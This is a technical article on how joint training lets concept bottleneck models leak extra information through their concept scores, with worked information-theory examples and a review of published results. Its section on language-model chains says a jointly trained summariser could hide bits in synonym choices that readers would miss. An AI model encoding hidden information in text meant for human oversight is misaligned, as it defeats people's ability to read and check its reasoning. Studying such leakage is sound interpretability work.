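# Joint and independent training of components as a cause of information leakage in factored models

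## Factored systems and three ways to train them

A factored model solves a task in stages, and people can read the result that each stage passes to the next. For example, a factored model that identifies the species of a bird in a photograph first predicts a list of attributes, such as whether the wings are black and whether the beak is hooked, and then predicts the species from that list alone. If the model mistakes a brown wing for a black one, a person can find the error in the list and correct it. An ordinary neural network goes from pixels to species without producing such a list.

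The encoder turns the photograph into attributes, and the head turns those attributes into a species. The list of numbers passed between them is the intermediate. Each number has a stated meaning; the first, for example, is meant to stand only for "black wings". The design's usefulness depends on the numbers carrying no other information. If the "black wings" number also carries hints about the beak, or about the species directly, the stated meanings no longer account for everything the head can use. This extra information is called leakage, and how much there is depends a good deal on how the two components are trained.

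Classifying things by way of named attributes goes back at least to 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea for modern networks and gave it its current name. In a concept bottleneck model, or CBM, the attributes are the "concepts", and they form a bottleneck because the head has no other access to the image. One of the paper's two test cases was the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Crowdworkers, who were not birders, had marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they sometimes disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. They then kept only the attributes that hold for at least ten species,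 which left 112.

### The three losses

The training data are photographs x, each labeled with its true concepts c and true species y. The model consists of an encoder g and a head f, and its prediction is f(g(x)). The concept loss L_C sums the errors in the predicted concepts, and the task loss L_Y measures the error in the predicted species. Koh and colleagues named three ways to train g and f with these losses.

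| Scheme | What the encoder minimises | What the head minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), after which it is frozen | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict true concepts from photographs, and the head learns to predict species from true concepts. Errors in predicting the species never affect the encoder's training. The head first receives the encoder's predictions at test time, and these are uncertain and sometimes wrong, unlike the true concepts it was trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) calls this a mismatch between training and testing.

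Sequential training removes the mismatch. The encoder is trained as before and then frozen, and the head learns from the encoder's outputs instead of the true concepts. If the encoder predicts beaks unreliably, the head can give them less weight. It can also learn unintended regularities in the encoder's outputs.

In joint training, the gradient of the task loss passes back through the head into the encoder. The encoder is therefore trained both to match the true concepts and to produce numbers that help the head, and the weight λ sets how much each goal counts relative to the other.

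Independent and sequential training produce the same encoder, because both train it with the same loss on the same data. Any surplus information in the encoder's outputs is therefore present under both schemes, but of the two, only sequential training lets the head learn to use it. Only joint training changes the encoder to improve performance on the task.

When λ is 0, the joint loss has no concept term, so nothing ties the first position to black wings, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network with a layer of 112 units. As λ grows, even a small drop in concept accuracy comes to outweigh any gain in species accuracy. The encoder then settles where the concept loss alone would put it, and the head learns to predict species from that encoder's outputs, which is why Koh and colleagues view sequential training as the limit of very large λ. The two schemes still differ slightly, because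 when two encoders match the concepts equally well, joint training with a huge λ favours the one that helps the head, while sequential training has no such preference.

The size of λ means little by itself. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds and 1 for their other test case, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, in each case looking for the best task accuracy that kept concept accuracy high. Because the concept term sums over concepts, the combined weight is 1.12 for the 112 bird attributes and 10 for the ten x-ray concepts.

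### Soft concepts, hard concepts and interventions

An encoder naturally outputs a score for "black wings", either a probability such as 0.93 or a logit, the unbounded number that a network converts into a probability. The model uses soft concepts if it passes these scores to the head, and hard concepts if it first rounds them to yes or no.

The difference matters because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains that a classifier's score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "black wings" and "no black wings", so it also carries some information about where the photograph lies relative to the others. A head can use that information even if the encoder never received a task signal. Rounding the scores removes much of it, but not necessarily all,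 because a set of yes-or-no values can together still roughly describe how the data is laid out. Mahinpei and colleagues observed this on images of handwritten digits, using meaningless hard concepts drawn at random.

In the original bird experiments, the independent head learned from true binary concepts, while the sequential and joint heads learned from logits. Comparing the three schemes there therefore also partly compares the kinds of numbers the head receives.

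An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time, to see how the answer changes. If the head uses each number the way its label suggests, correcting a mistake should help. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best of the three, as expected, because its head had been trained on true concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint x-ray model with λ at only 0.01. Giving it the true concepts made its predictions slightly worse, because its numbers had moved away from their labels and the head had learned to depend on those numbers.

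However, interventions can also work poorly for reasons other than leakage. A logit has no true value, so on the birds the same researchers had to set each corrected logit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. They suspected that this workaround partly explained why their sequential and joint models responded less to interventions. When they trained another joint model whose head received probabilities instead of logits, interventions worked better, but the model made more errors without them.

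### Entropy, mutual information and completeness

Saying how much a number gives away requires a unit. Entropy, written H(Y), measures how uncertain someone is about Y before looking. Roughly, it is the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to pin Y down, and the unit is the bit. Four equally likely species make 2 bits, and 200 equally likely species make about 7.6. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

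I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. If A and B are independent, their mutual information is zero. The conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is how much learning B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known.

A true yes-or-no attribute can supply at most 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to tell 200 species apart, but a soft score can supply more.

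A concept set is complete when I(Y;X|C) = 0, meaning that once the true concepts are known, the input gives no further information about the label. If a radiologist's grade is partly random, for example, ten x-ray concepts could be complete and still leave the grade uncertain, as long as seeing the x-ray itself would not help predict it any better. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives an example of an incomplete set: a list of animal attributes that lacks "scales" when the task includes recognising reptiles. He argues that incompleteness is normal in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything that will matter.

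CUB is unusual in this respect because the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same 112 values. The full set is therefore complete as long as no two species share the same list of values. To study incompleteness on CUB, researchers have to remove concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga cuts the set to 22.

When the concept set is incomplete, a head that receives only the true concepts cannot reach the accuracy that the photograph would allow, so extra information leaked through the concept scores can improve accuracy. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* treats an insufficient concept set as one of two reasons why heads trained on predicted probabilities predict labels more accurately than heads trained on true concepts.

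### Defining and scoring leakage

Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for what the encoder outputs in its place. Leakage toward the label is present when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) is greater than I(Cᵢ;Y), that is, when the prediction reveals more about the species than the truth would. Leakage between concepts is the analogous excess with another concept in place of the label. Two scores put numbers on these, and *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes both in words. Leaving aside any rescaling, they come to this:

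CTL = average over concepts i of [ I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y) ]

ICL = average over pairs i, j of [ I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) ]

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage and ICL for interconcept leakage. Definitions of ICL vary a little. Espinosa Zarlenga compares the predicted concept i with the *true* concept j, while the formula above compares two predicted concepts.

A small invented example shows what CTL measures. Suppose there are four equally common species and two attributes, and the encoder outputs the following scores for black wings:

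| Species | Black wings | Hooked beak | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | 0.95 |
| Second | yes | no | 0.85 |
| Third | no | yes | 0.15 |
| Fourth | no | no | 0.05 |

Identifying the species among the four candidates takes 2 bits. The true wing attribute narrows the four to two, so it supplies 1 bit. The wing score identifies the species, so it supplies 2 bits. The wing concept therefore leaks 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the label. If the beak predictions leak nothing, CTL, the average over the two concepts, is 0.5 bits. The wing score also reveals the beak shape, although the two true attributes are unrelated, so ICL is 1 bit.

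All four wing scores are correct when rounded at 0.5. Concept accuracy is therefore 100% even though a full bit has leaked, because accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls, and the leaked information is in its distance from the threshold. Replacing a score with its true value could expose the problem. If the head relies on the wing score alone, and a second-species bird's score is changed from 0.85 to 1, the nearest score the head was trained on is 0.95. The head will then probably change its prediction from the second species, which is correct, to the first.

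In real models, too, concept accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. The joint bird model of Koh and colleagues got 3.1% of concepts wrong on average, against 3.4% for the other two schemes, so judged by concept accuracy it looks like the least leaky of the three. Espinosa Zarlenga built a more extreme case, a model that passes 500 unlabelled numbers to the head alongside 22 bird concepts. Its concept predictions scored 93.65% on ROC-AUC, a standard measure of how well scores separate yes from no, against 93.90% for an independently trained model. Concept accuracy does give some hint of leakage. Within jointly trained models that take several kinds of input, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports lower CTL for concepts that the model detected at least moderately well than for those it detected badly. This is a tendency across concepts and can't be used to determine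 the leakage of any one of them.

CTL treats concepts one at a time, and this has an odd consequence. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, score the whole list at once:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

The second measure is what the predictions add about the label for someone who already knows all the true concepts. In the example above it equals zero, because wings and beak together determine the species. Removing the beak from the concept set raises it to 1 bit. So the same wing score counts as leaky under CTL in both cases, but under the second measure only when the concept set is incomplete. Someone who wants each number to represent the concept it is named for should prefer CTL, while someone who worries only about information from outside the concept set has reason to prefer the second measure.

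Neither quantity is directly observable for continuous scores. Makonnen and colleagues estimate theirs by training two classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the true and predicted concepts together, and comparing how well each predicts the label. A few of their simulations produced negative leakage, which is impossible and must come from estimation error. Low scores also need careful interpretation. In *Measuring What Matters*, an architecture called ECBM has a CTL of 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a plain CBM, because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. CTL and ICL depend only on the encoder's output, so an independent and a sequential model that share an encoder get identical scores, even if only the sequential model's head has learned to use the extra information.

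### When the intermediate is text

The three schemes also apply to a chain of language models. Suppose one model, the encoder, turns a long medical record into a short summary, and a second, the head, answers a doctor's question from the summary alone. The summary is the intermediate, and its stated meaning is what an ordinary reader would understand from it.

In independent training, the first model learns from human-written summaries, and the second learns to answer questions from those same summaries. In sequential training, the first model is frozen and the second learns from its output. Joint training also updates the first model based on success on the final answer. Because words are discrete, the gradient of the task loss cannot pass back through them as it does through a score, so training often uses a reward for the whole summary. A penalty for straying from human-like text can then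 replace the concept loss, with its weight corresponding to λ.

Text is discrete, like hard concepts, but it can carry far more information. A list of 112 yes-or-no values can hold at most 112 bits, whatever the encoder does. A summary has no such fixed limit. If it contains twenty places where either of two synonyms would do, those word choices can carry 20 extra bits that no ordinary reader would notice. Independence is also harder to achieve with text, because two models that descend from the same pretrained model share wording habits before any of the three training schemes begins.

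Measuring leakage is the harder problem. CTL subtracts what the true concept reveals from what the predicted concept reveals, so it needs a single true value for the concept. Whether crows have black wings has such a value, but a free-form summary does not, because many different summaries of one medical record are equally correct.

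## Why the task gradient adds information to the intermediate

Training lowers a loss by moving each adjustable number a small step downhill, and the gradient gives the slope. Write ĉⱼ for the score that the encoder outputs for concept j. Under joint training, the slope of the loss with respect to that score has two parts:

∂L/∂ĉⱼ = λ · ∂L_C/∂ĉⱼ + ∂L_Y/∂ĉⱼ

The first part of the gradient pulls the score toward the true concept value. The second part, the task gradient, moves the score in whichever direction improves the head's prediction. It depends on the correct label and the head's current prediction and weights, but not on the true concept value. Replacing all the "black wings" annotations with random values would change the first part but not the second.

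In sequential and independent training, the encoder receives no task gradient. Koh and colleagues saw this gradient as an advantage of joint training because it lets the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its predictions.

In this example with invented numbers, a crow and a raven have equally black wings. For the crow, the encoder gives black wings a score of 0.99, and the head gives "crow" a probability of 0.6 and "raven" 0.4. The head's weight on the wing logit is 1 higher for "crow" than for "raven". With the usual losses, the concept part of the slope on that logit is λ(0.99 − 1), or −0.01λ. The task part is −(1 − 0.6) × 1, or −0.4. If λ is 0.01, as in the original bird model, the task part is 4,000 times larger.

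Both slopes are negative, so the crow's wing score rises. For a raven with the same wing score and an equally uncertain prediction from the head, the task part is +0.4, and the score falls. The wings are equally black, but their scores move apart because the labels differ.

The concept part of the gradient also shrinks as a score approaches the true value. At a score of 0.99 it is a hundredth of its maximum, so the pull toward the stated meaning is weakest for concepts the encoder already predicts well. The task part shrinks too, but only once the head assigns high probability to the correct species.

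### How much there is to gain

Classifiers usually train on log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the correct label. A head that can only guess between two equally likely labels has a log loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which equals one bit.

A head's average log loss splits into two terms:

task loss = H(Y|Ĉ) + D

H(Y|Ĉ) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the scores are known. D measures how far the head's probabilities are from the correct ones given those scores, and is never negative. Espinosa Zarlenga splits the task loss into these two terms in a proof about which encoders minimise it. If the head is flexible enough, training can bring D to zero, so the best head's loss is H(Y|Ĉ).

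The encoder can then lower the task loss only by making the scores more informative about the label. It can do this by detecting wings more accurately or by making the wing score vary with the shape of the tail.

There is a ceiling on this gain. Suppose the intermediate carries the true concepts C and some additional information R. The remaining uncertainty is

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The encoder computes R from the photograph, and processing a photograph can't create new information about the label. Therefore I(Y;R|C) is at most I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the photograph adds to the true concepts. This limit on what leakage can add is zero when the concept set is complete. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing their leakage measure by this limit to express it as a share of the possible leakage, which would require training one more classifier, on the inputs and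 true concepts together.

In the earlier example of four equally common species, removing the beak from the concept set leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A clear photograph would resolve it, so the ceiling is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

The limit on leakage depends on the input as well as on the missing concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which these concepts don't cover. Joint training can fill this gap only as far as the biopsy contains signs of spread. If it contains none, the encoder has no information about spread to leak, even though spread matters a great deal to the patient.

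The ceiling applies to new inputs from the same population, and the apparent gain on the training set can be larger. If every training x-ray is unique, a large network can memorise each one's label, including any part of a radiologist's grade that was due to chance. Joint training can then pass memorised labels through the concept scores without improving predictions for new patients.

### Why leakage can pay when the concept set is complete

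Leakage can still improve task performance when the concept set is complete, even though the ceiling is then zero. The ceiling assumes a head that receives the true concepts and makes the best possible use of them. Real heads often can't represent the right rule, and they receive predicted concepts instead of the true ones.

Suppose the label is "yes" when a bird has exactly one of two attributes, black wings or a hooked beak. The true attributes determine the label, so the set is complete. But a linear head, which adds up weighted scores and compares the total with a threshold, can't express "exactly one". If the four combinations are equally common, the best linear head on the true attributes assigns each label a probability of 0.5, and its log loss is 0.693 nats. All of this loss is D, because H(Y|C) is zero.

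An encoder can remove the difficulty by distorting its scores:

| Black wings | Hooked beak | Wing score | Beak score | Sum of the two logits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.73 | 0.73 | 2 | no |
| yes | no | 0.993 | 0.27 | 4 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.27 | 0.993 | 4 | yes |
| no | no | 0.007 | 0.007 | −10 | no |

Every score still rounds to the correct attribute, but the head now only needs to check whether the sum exceeds 3, because the encoder has already done part of the computation. A true wing attribute alone gives no information about this label, while the distorted wing score determines it. Parisini and colleagues divide their concepts-task leakage score by the entropy of the label, so here it reaches its maximum of 1. The measure of Makonnen and colleagues is zero because the concept set is complete.

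Designers often choose linear heads because people can read their weights. Parisini and colleagues warn that more leakage can offset some of this gain in readability. They also note that an overly simple head and an incomplete concept set can both lower accuracy on true concepts and increase leakage under joint training. To tell the two problems apart, they recommend training increasingly flexible heads on the true concepts. If accuracy stays low even with very flexible heads, the concepts are probably incomplete.

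Imperfect concept predictions also leave information for the task gradient to add. Consider again the four species, which have black wings and a hooked beak, only black wings, only a hooked beak, and neither. One blurred photograph narrows the bird to the first or fourth species, and another narrows it to the second or third. In both cases, the correct probability is 0.5 for black wings and 0.5 for a hooked beak. The encoder therefore outputs the same two scores for both photographs, and the head cannot rule out any of the four species, even though each photograph ruled out two.

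The lost bit concerns how the attributes go together, which a list of separate probabilities can't express. The encoder could restore it by giving black wings 0.51 in the first photograph and 0.49 in the second. This raises the concept loss by only 0.0002 nats, and a flexible head could use the difference to recover up to 0.693 nats. Training therefore depends on how much information the photograph adds to the *predicted* concepts, which can be positive even when the photograph adds nothing to the true ones.

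Parisini and colleagues say that leakage between concepts may help a model correct its errors when it predicts some concepts badly. They also trained a model jointly on a synthetic task whose label was "yes" if either of two concepts held. The concept set was complete and the rule was simple enough for a linear head. Even so, with λ at 0.01, the distribution of the first concept's scores looked more like the label than like the concept. The encoder was uncertain about some inputs, so imperfect prediction may have contributed.

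### A worked example of the trade

Suppose a dataset contains two bird species in equal numbers, and every bird has black wings. The species differ only in their tails, which are not on the concept list. The photographs show the tails clearly, so leakage can reach the full 0.693 nats of information about the species.

If the encoder's highest possible score is 0.99 and it gives every bird that score for black wings, the concept loss is −ln 0.99, or 0.010 nats. The scores don't distinguish the species, so the task loss is 0.693 nats.

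Now let the encoder output 0.99 for one species and 0.90 for the other. The second score costs −ln 0.90, or 0.105 nats, and the average concept loss becomes 0.058. Concept accuracy is still 100%, because both scores round to "yes". The concept loss has risen by about 0.048 nats, while the task loss can fall by up to 0.693. Leakage lowers the joint loss whenever

0.048 × λ < 0.693

which holds for λ below about 14.5. The bird model of Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01, more than a thousand times smaller.

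A smaller gap between the scores costs less concept loss, so it pays at larger values of λ. It is also harder for the head to use:

| Scores for the two species | Rise in concept loss (nats) | Break-even λ | Gap between logits | Weight needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.048 | 14.5 | 2.40 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.0051 | 137 | 0.70 | 13.1 |
| 0.99 and 0.989 | 0.00051 | 1,370 | 0.10 | 95 |

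The last column assumes a linear head that reads logits, with its threshold halfway between the two scores. Reaching the full gain of 0.693 nats would take an infinitely large weight, but a head that is correct with 99% confidence gets more than 98% of it. If the head reads probabilities instead, the scores 0.99 and 0.90 are only 0.09 apart, and the required weight rises from 3.8 to about 102. The choice between logits and probabilities therefore affects how easily the head can use a small signal, even though both contain the same information.

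Real scores also vary between photographs of the same species. Suppose this variation is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 logit. A head that places its threshold in the middle of the gap then gets 12% of the birds wrong when the gap is 2.40 logits, and 36% when it is 0.70. The encoder would have to produce very consistent wing scores within each species to keep such a small signal useful.

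### Why a larger λ shrinks the signal without removing it

In the worked example, leakage can lower the total loss at any value of λ, provided the gap between the scores is small enough and the head can still separate them. Raising λ therefore favours a smaller gap and a more sensitive head.

The same thing happens when a photograph leaves the concept uncertain. Suppose black wings are present in 90% of photographs that look like a certain blurred one. The concept loss is lowest when the score is 0.9, where its slope is zero. The task loss usually still has a slope there. If that slope is −0.4, as in the crow example, a small rise in the logit lowers the task loss without changing the concept loss to first order.

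For a shift of ε logits, the gain is about 0.4ε and the cost is about 0.045λε². The factor 0.045 is half of 0.9 × 0.1, the curvature of the concept loss at that point. Joint training then settles where the two slopes cancel:

ε ≈ 4.4/λ

The wing score moves from 0.9 to about 0.904 when λ is 100, and to about 0.902 when λ is 200. Doubling λ halves the shift, but no finite λ eliminates it as long as the task loss has a nonzero slope at 0.9.

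In practice, other things can stop the leak. Noise can hide a very small gap, and computers store numbers with limited precision. Many training methods also penalise large weights in the head, which can create a λ above which the best solution does not leak. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on λ. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage at a range of λ values and found that it fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero.

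A larger λ reduces the influence of the task gradient relative to the concept gradient, but it doesn't add pressure to remove information that a score already carries.

### Sufficient and minimal representations

In statistics, a score is *sufficient* for a concept if it keeps all the information the input provides about that concept, and *minimal* if it carries no other information about the input. A sufficient wing score gives the head as much information about the wings as the photograph contains. A minimal wing score would be the same for every black-winged bird, regardless of species, pose or lighting.

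Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the standard training objective rewards the first property and ignores the second. The information that a score carries about the photograph splits into two parts:

I(Ĉⱼ;X) = I(Ĉⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

The first part is information about the concept, which can't exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no concept. The second part is all the other information, which is zero for a minimal score. Lowering the average concept loss raises the lower bound on the first part, which is H(Cⱼ) minus that loss. Neither the concept loss nor the task loss has a term that reduces the second part. In the worked example the concept never varies, so the first part is zero and the whole bit that the wing score carries about the species is surplus.

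Almudévar and colleagues say that in the worst case a concept's representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept objective. This is possible if the representation is a long list of numbers, or if a flexible network sits between it and the concept prediction. But if the representation is a single score that the model uses directly as a probability, the concept loss is lowest only when the score equals the correct probability. Changing the score to store other information therefore increases the loss, though the increase can be tiny. Changing a score from 0.99 to 0.9900001 alters the loss by at most about 0.00001 nats, and the later digits could in principle hold a good deal of information.

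Even a correct probability is usually not minimal. A crow in sunlight might reasonably get 0.99 for black wings and a crow in shade 0.80. The difference gives the head information about the lighting, although both birds have black wings. An encoder can be both sufficient and minimal only when the photograph leaves no doubt about whether the wings are black. Otherwise the score has to reflect how clear the evidence is, which is information about the photograph.

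Surplus information of this kind needs no task gradient. What joint training adds is a preference for surplus that helps predict the label.

Almudévar and colleagues looked for both kinds of surplus in jointly trained models. One of their datasets, Shapes3D, consists of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The task was to name the object's shape, and the concepts were the object's colour and size. They filtered the pictures so that the wall and floor colours, which were not on the concept list, also helped determine the shape, but the orientation did not. They then trained classifiers to predict each unlisted property, first from the true concepts alone and then from the true concepts and the model's intermediate together.

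The concept bottleneck model's intermediate removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary network. The concept loss may therefore have reduced the surplus information, but some information about orientation remained even though neither loss rewarded keeping it. The intermediate removed a similar share of the uncertainty, 18.1%, about the wall and floor colours, which did help with the task.

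On MPI3D, a second set of generated images, the result was closer to what the task gradient should produce. The intermediate removed 28.1% of the uncertainty about an unlisted property that helped with the task, and only 7.4% for one that didn't. Together, the two datasets are weak evidence about how strongly the task gradient selects what leaks, because networks encode some properties more easily than others, whether or not those properties help.

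## How two jointly trained components settle on a shared code

A wing score that also varies with the shape of the tail helps only a head that uses the score as information about the tail. In joint training, the encoder and the head change at the same time, so a new signal and a way of using it can develop together, which is called co-adaptation.

Take again the two black-winged species that differ only in their tails. Let a be half the gap between their wing logits, positive if the long-tailed species gets the higher score. Let w be the head's weight on that logit, positive if a high score counts as evidence for the long-tailed species. With the head's threshold midway between the two scores,

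task loss = ln(1 + e^(−aw))

The slope with respect to a is proportional to w, and the slope with respect to w is proportional to a. Varying the wing score therefore doesn't reduce the loss if the head gives it no weight, and giving it weight doesn't help if the score doesn't vary. But training starts from random values, so a and w usually start slightly away from zero, and each then drives the other's growth. If both start positive, a high wing score comes to mean "long tail", and if both start negative, it comes to mean "short tail". The two codes work equally well because the loss depends only on the product aw. The concept loss penalises a wide gap but doesn't favour either code.

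Separate training breaks this loop. The true value of "black wings" is "yes" for all of these birds, so an independent head has no variation to learn a code from. A sequential head can learn to use an accidental gap in the encoder's outputs, but the encoder is frozen, so the gap never widens.

### Shortcuts that fit every label

In the wing example, the score still rounds to the right value, but without concept labels it can round to the wrong one. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained encoders and heads jointly on task labels alone, which corresponds to a λ of 0.

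In one task, the input is two images of handwritten digits and the label is their sum. Each concept can take ten values, but training doesn't determine which value represents which digit. One trained encoder used the value 0 for images of a 4 and the value 1 for images of a 3. The head had learned a matching addition table, in which 0 and 0 make 8, and 0 and 1 make 7. When the researchers renamed the values to match the digits, this became the ordinary addition table. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) treats such renaming as harmless, because the concepts and the rule are the same under other names. However, a head from another training run could well use different names, and would then produce wrong sums from this encoder's output.

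Other solutions can't be repaired by renaming. Suppose the label is whether the sum of the two digits is odd. An encoder can output 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. The labels are still correct because the parity of the sum doesn't change, but a 3 and a 7 now have the same intermediate value.

This can happen even when people write the head's rule by hand and training never changes it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) analysed such cases as "reasoning shortcuts". In a driving example from Bortolotti and colleagues, a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops the car correctly, because both call for stopping. The confusion causes errors once a new situation requires telling them apart.

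When training also changes the head, the rule can go wrong along with the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues call the result a joint reasoning shortcut. In their example, the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The encoder outputs each digit's parity, and the head subtracts the second number from the first:

| Pair | In the training data | Encoder outputs | Correct label | Head's answer |
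|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | yes | 0 and 0 | 0 (even) | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | yes | 1 and 1 | 0 (even) | 0 |
| 7 and 2 | yes | 1 and 0 | 1 (odd) | 1 |
| 2 and 7 | no | 0 and 1 | 1 (odd) | −1 |

The model fits all the training labels but fails on every pair of the kind missing from the training data. If the head had been fixed to the correct rule, the model would have classified the last row correctly with the same parity-only encoder.

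Bortolotti and colleagues used an approximate counting program on a version limited to the digits 0 to 4, and estimated 64 shortcuts with the rule fixed and about 100,000 with a learned rule. Most of the difference comes from heads that differ only on concept values the encoder never outputs. Counting such heads as one leaves about 127 shortcuts.

### When training recovers the intended meanings

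Bortolotti and colleagues say that a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming, and if its head undoes those changes and then applies the correct rule. They prove that training on labels alone recovers these meanings under the following conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts, so a good enough encoder could read every digit.
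- The true concepts determine the label. This is stricter than having a complete concept set, which allows for random labels.
- The head is never as confident about a mixture of two concept values that lead to different labels as it is about the better of the two values alone.
- No encoder and head that give one definite output for each input fit the training labels with unintended meanings.
- Training reaches the best possible fit to the labels.

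The condition on mixtures excludes a head that, given 0.85 for black wings, becomes fully certain of one species even though 0 and 1 would point to different species. Bortolotti and colleagues show that common heads based on probabilistic logic satisfy this condition, but concept bottleneck models in general need not. The condition on definite shortcuts is hard to check in practice. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a given set of constraints admits shortcuts, and how much computation this takes.

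Adding digits meets the conditions if the same encoder reads the two images separately. Predicting parity doesn't, and the difference shows in the F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and count both false alarms and missed cases:

| Task | Head | Labels | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the digits | learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
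| Parity of the sum | correct rule supplied | 0.99 | 0.43 | not applicable |

Concept labels help, but they don't fix the head alone. In the version with the missing kind of pair, full concept labels raised the label score on those pairs from 0.01 to 0.40. Training the head on true digits without giving the encoder concept labels left the score at 0.01. Doing both raised it to 0.97.

A few labels may be enough to rule out some unintended meanings. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to show what each concept should look like, which distinguishes between assignments that fit the task labels equally well.

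### Changed meaning and extra information

The parity encoder's output carries less information than its stated meaning, while the leaky wing score carries more. A digit drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 carries about 3.3 bits, but its parity carries only 1. The wing score keeps its stated meaning, since it still rounds correctly, but it also carries information about the tail.

Different measurements detect the two problems. An encoder that outputs only two values can get at most two of the ten digits right, so its concept accuracy is low. CTL doesn't detect this problem. If all digit pairs are equally common, neither one true digit nor its parity gives any information about the parity of the sum, so CTL is zero. For the wing score, CTL detects the problem and concept accuracy doesn't.

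*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict "male" and encodes extra information, the name of a basketball team, in its score for "young". The paper tests for this by training a simple classifier on the scores for only those concepts whose true values correlate least with the label. If that classifier predicts the label well, the scores probably contain information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent.

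When concept supervision is weak, it can be hard to distinguish a concept whose meaning has changed from one that carries extra information, as in the "either of two concepts" task of Parisini and colleagues. In an ordinary CBM, a full set of concept labels largely prevents changes in meaning, but the concepts can still carry extra information.

Interventions test how the head uses the concepts, which neither concept accuracy nor CTL measures. Espinosa Zarlenga treats them as a practical check on whether a model reasons from concepts as the experts who labelled them would. He also argues that leakage need not prevent this, because a model can be trained to respond correctly to true concepts while still using extra information when it is available.

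### Swapping heads between bird models

If a shared code were as arbitrary as the two tail codes, two separately trained models should rarely be able to decode each other's concepts. In 2023, a researcher tested this on the CUB bird dataset in a small, informal study that was unfinished when it appeared.

The study kept 109 attributes and labelled each photograph individually, without the majority vote within species. The vote lets a model recognise the species first and then look up all its attributes. Individual labels are noisier, and annotators often marked an attribute as not visible. The models started from an Inception v3 image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Each concept had its own small two-layer network on top, and another two-layer network served as the head. These added networks started from new random values in every run.

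The researcher measured accuracy on test photographs, first with the predicted concepts and then with every concept replaced by its true value. To reduce annotation errors, the researcher got the replacement values by averaging labels in the training set.

| Training | Accuracy with predicted concepts | Accuracy with all concepts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
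| Independent | near 0% | about 50% |

The write-up also gives about 40% in one place for the independent model with replaced concepts, but the models rank in the same order with either figure. The joint model had by far the best accuracy and lost most of it when the true values replaced the predicted ones, which suggests that its head relied on something the true values lacked. The sequential model also lost accuracy, although its encoder had never received a task gradient, so part of the loss may come from the change in the kind of numbers the head received. The independent model's near-zero result is an extreme case of the mismatch between training and testing, which the researcher put down to severe overfitting.

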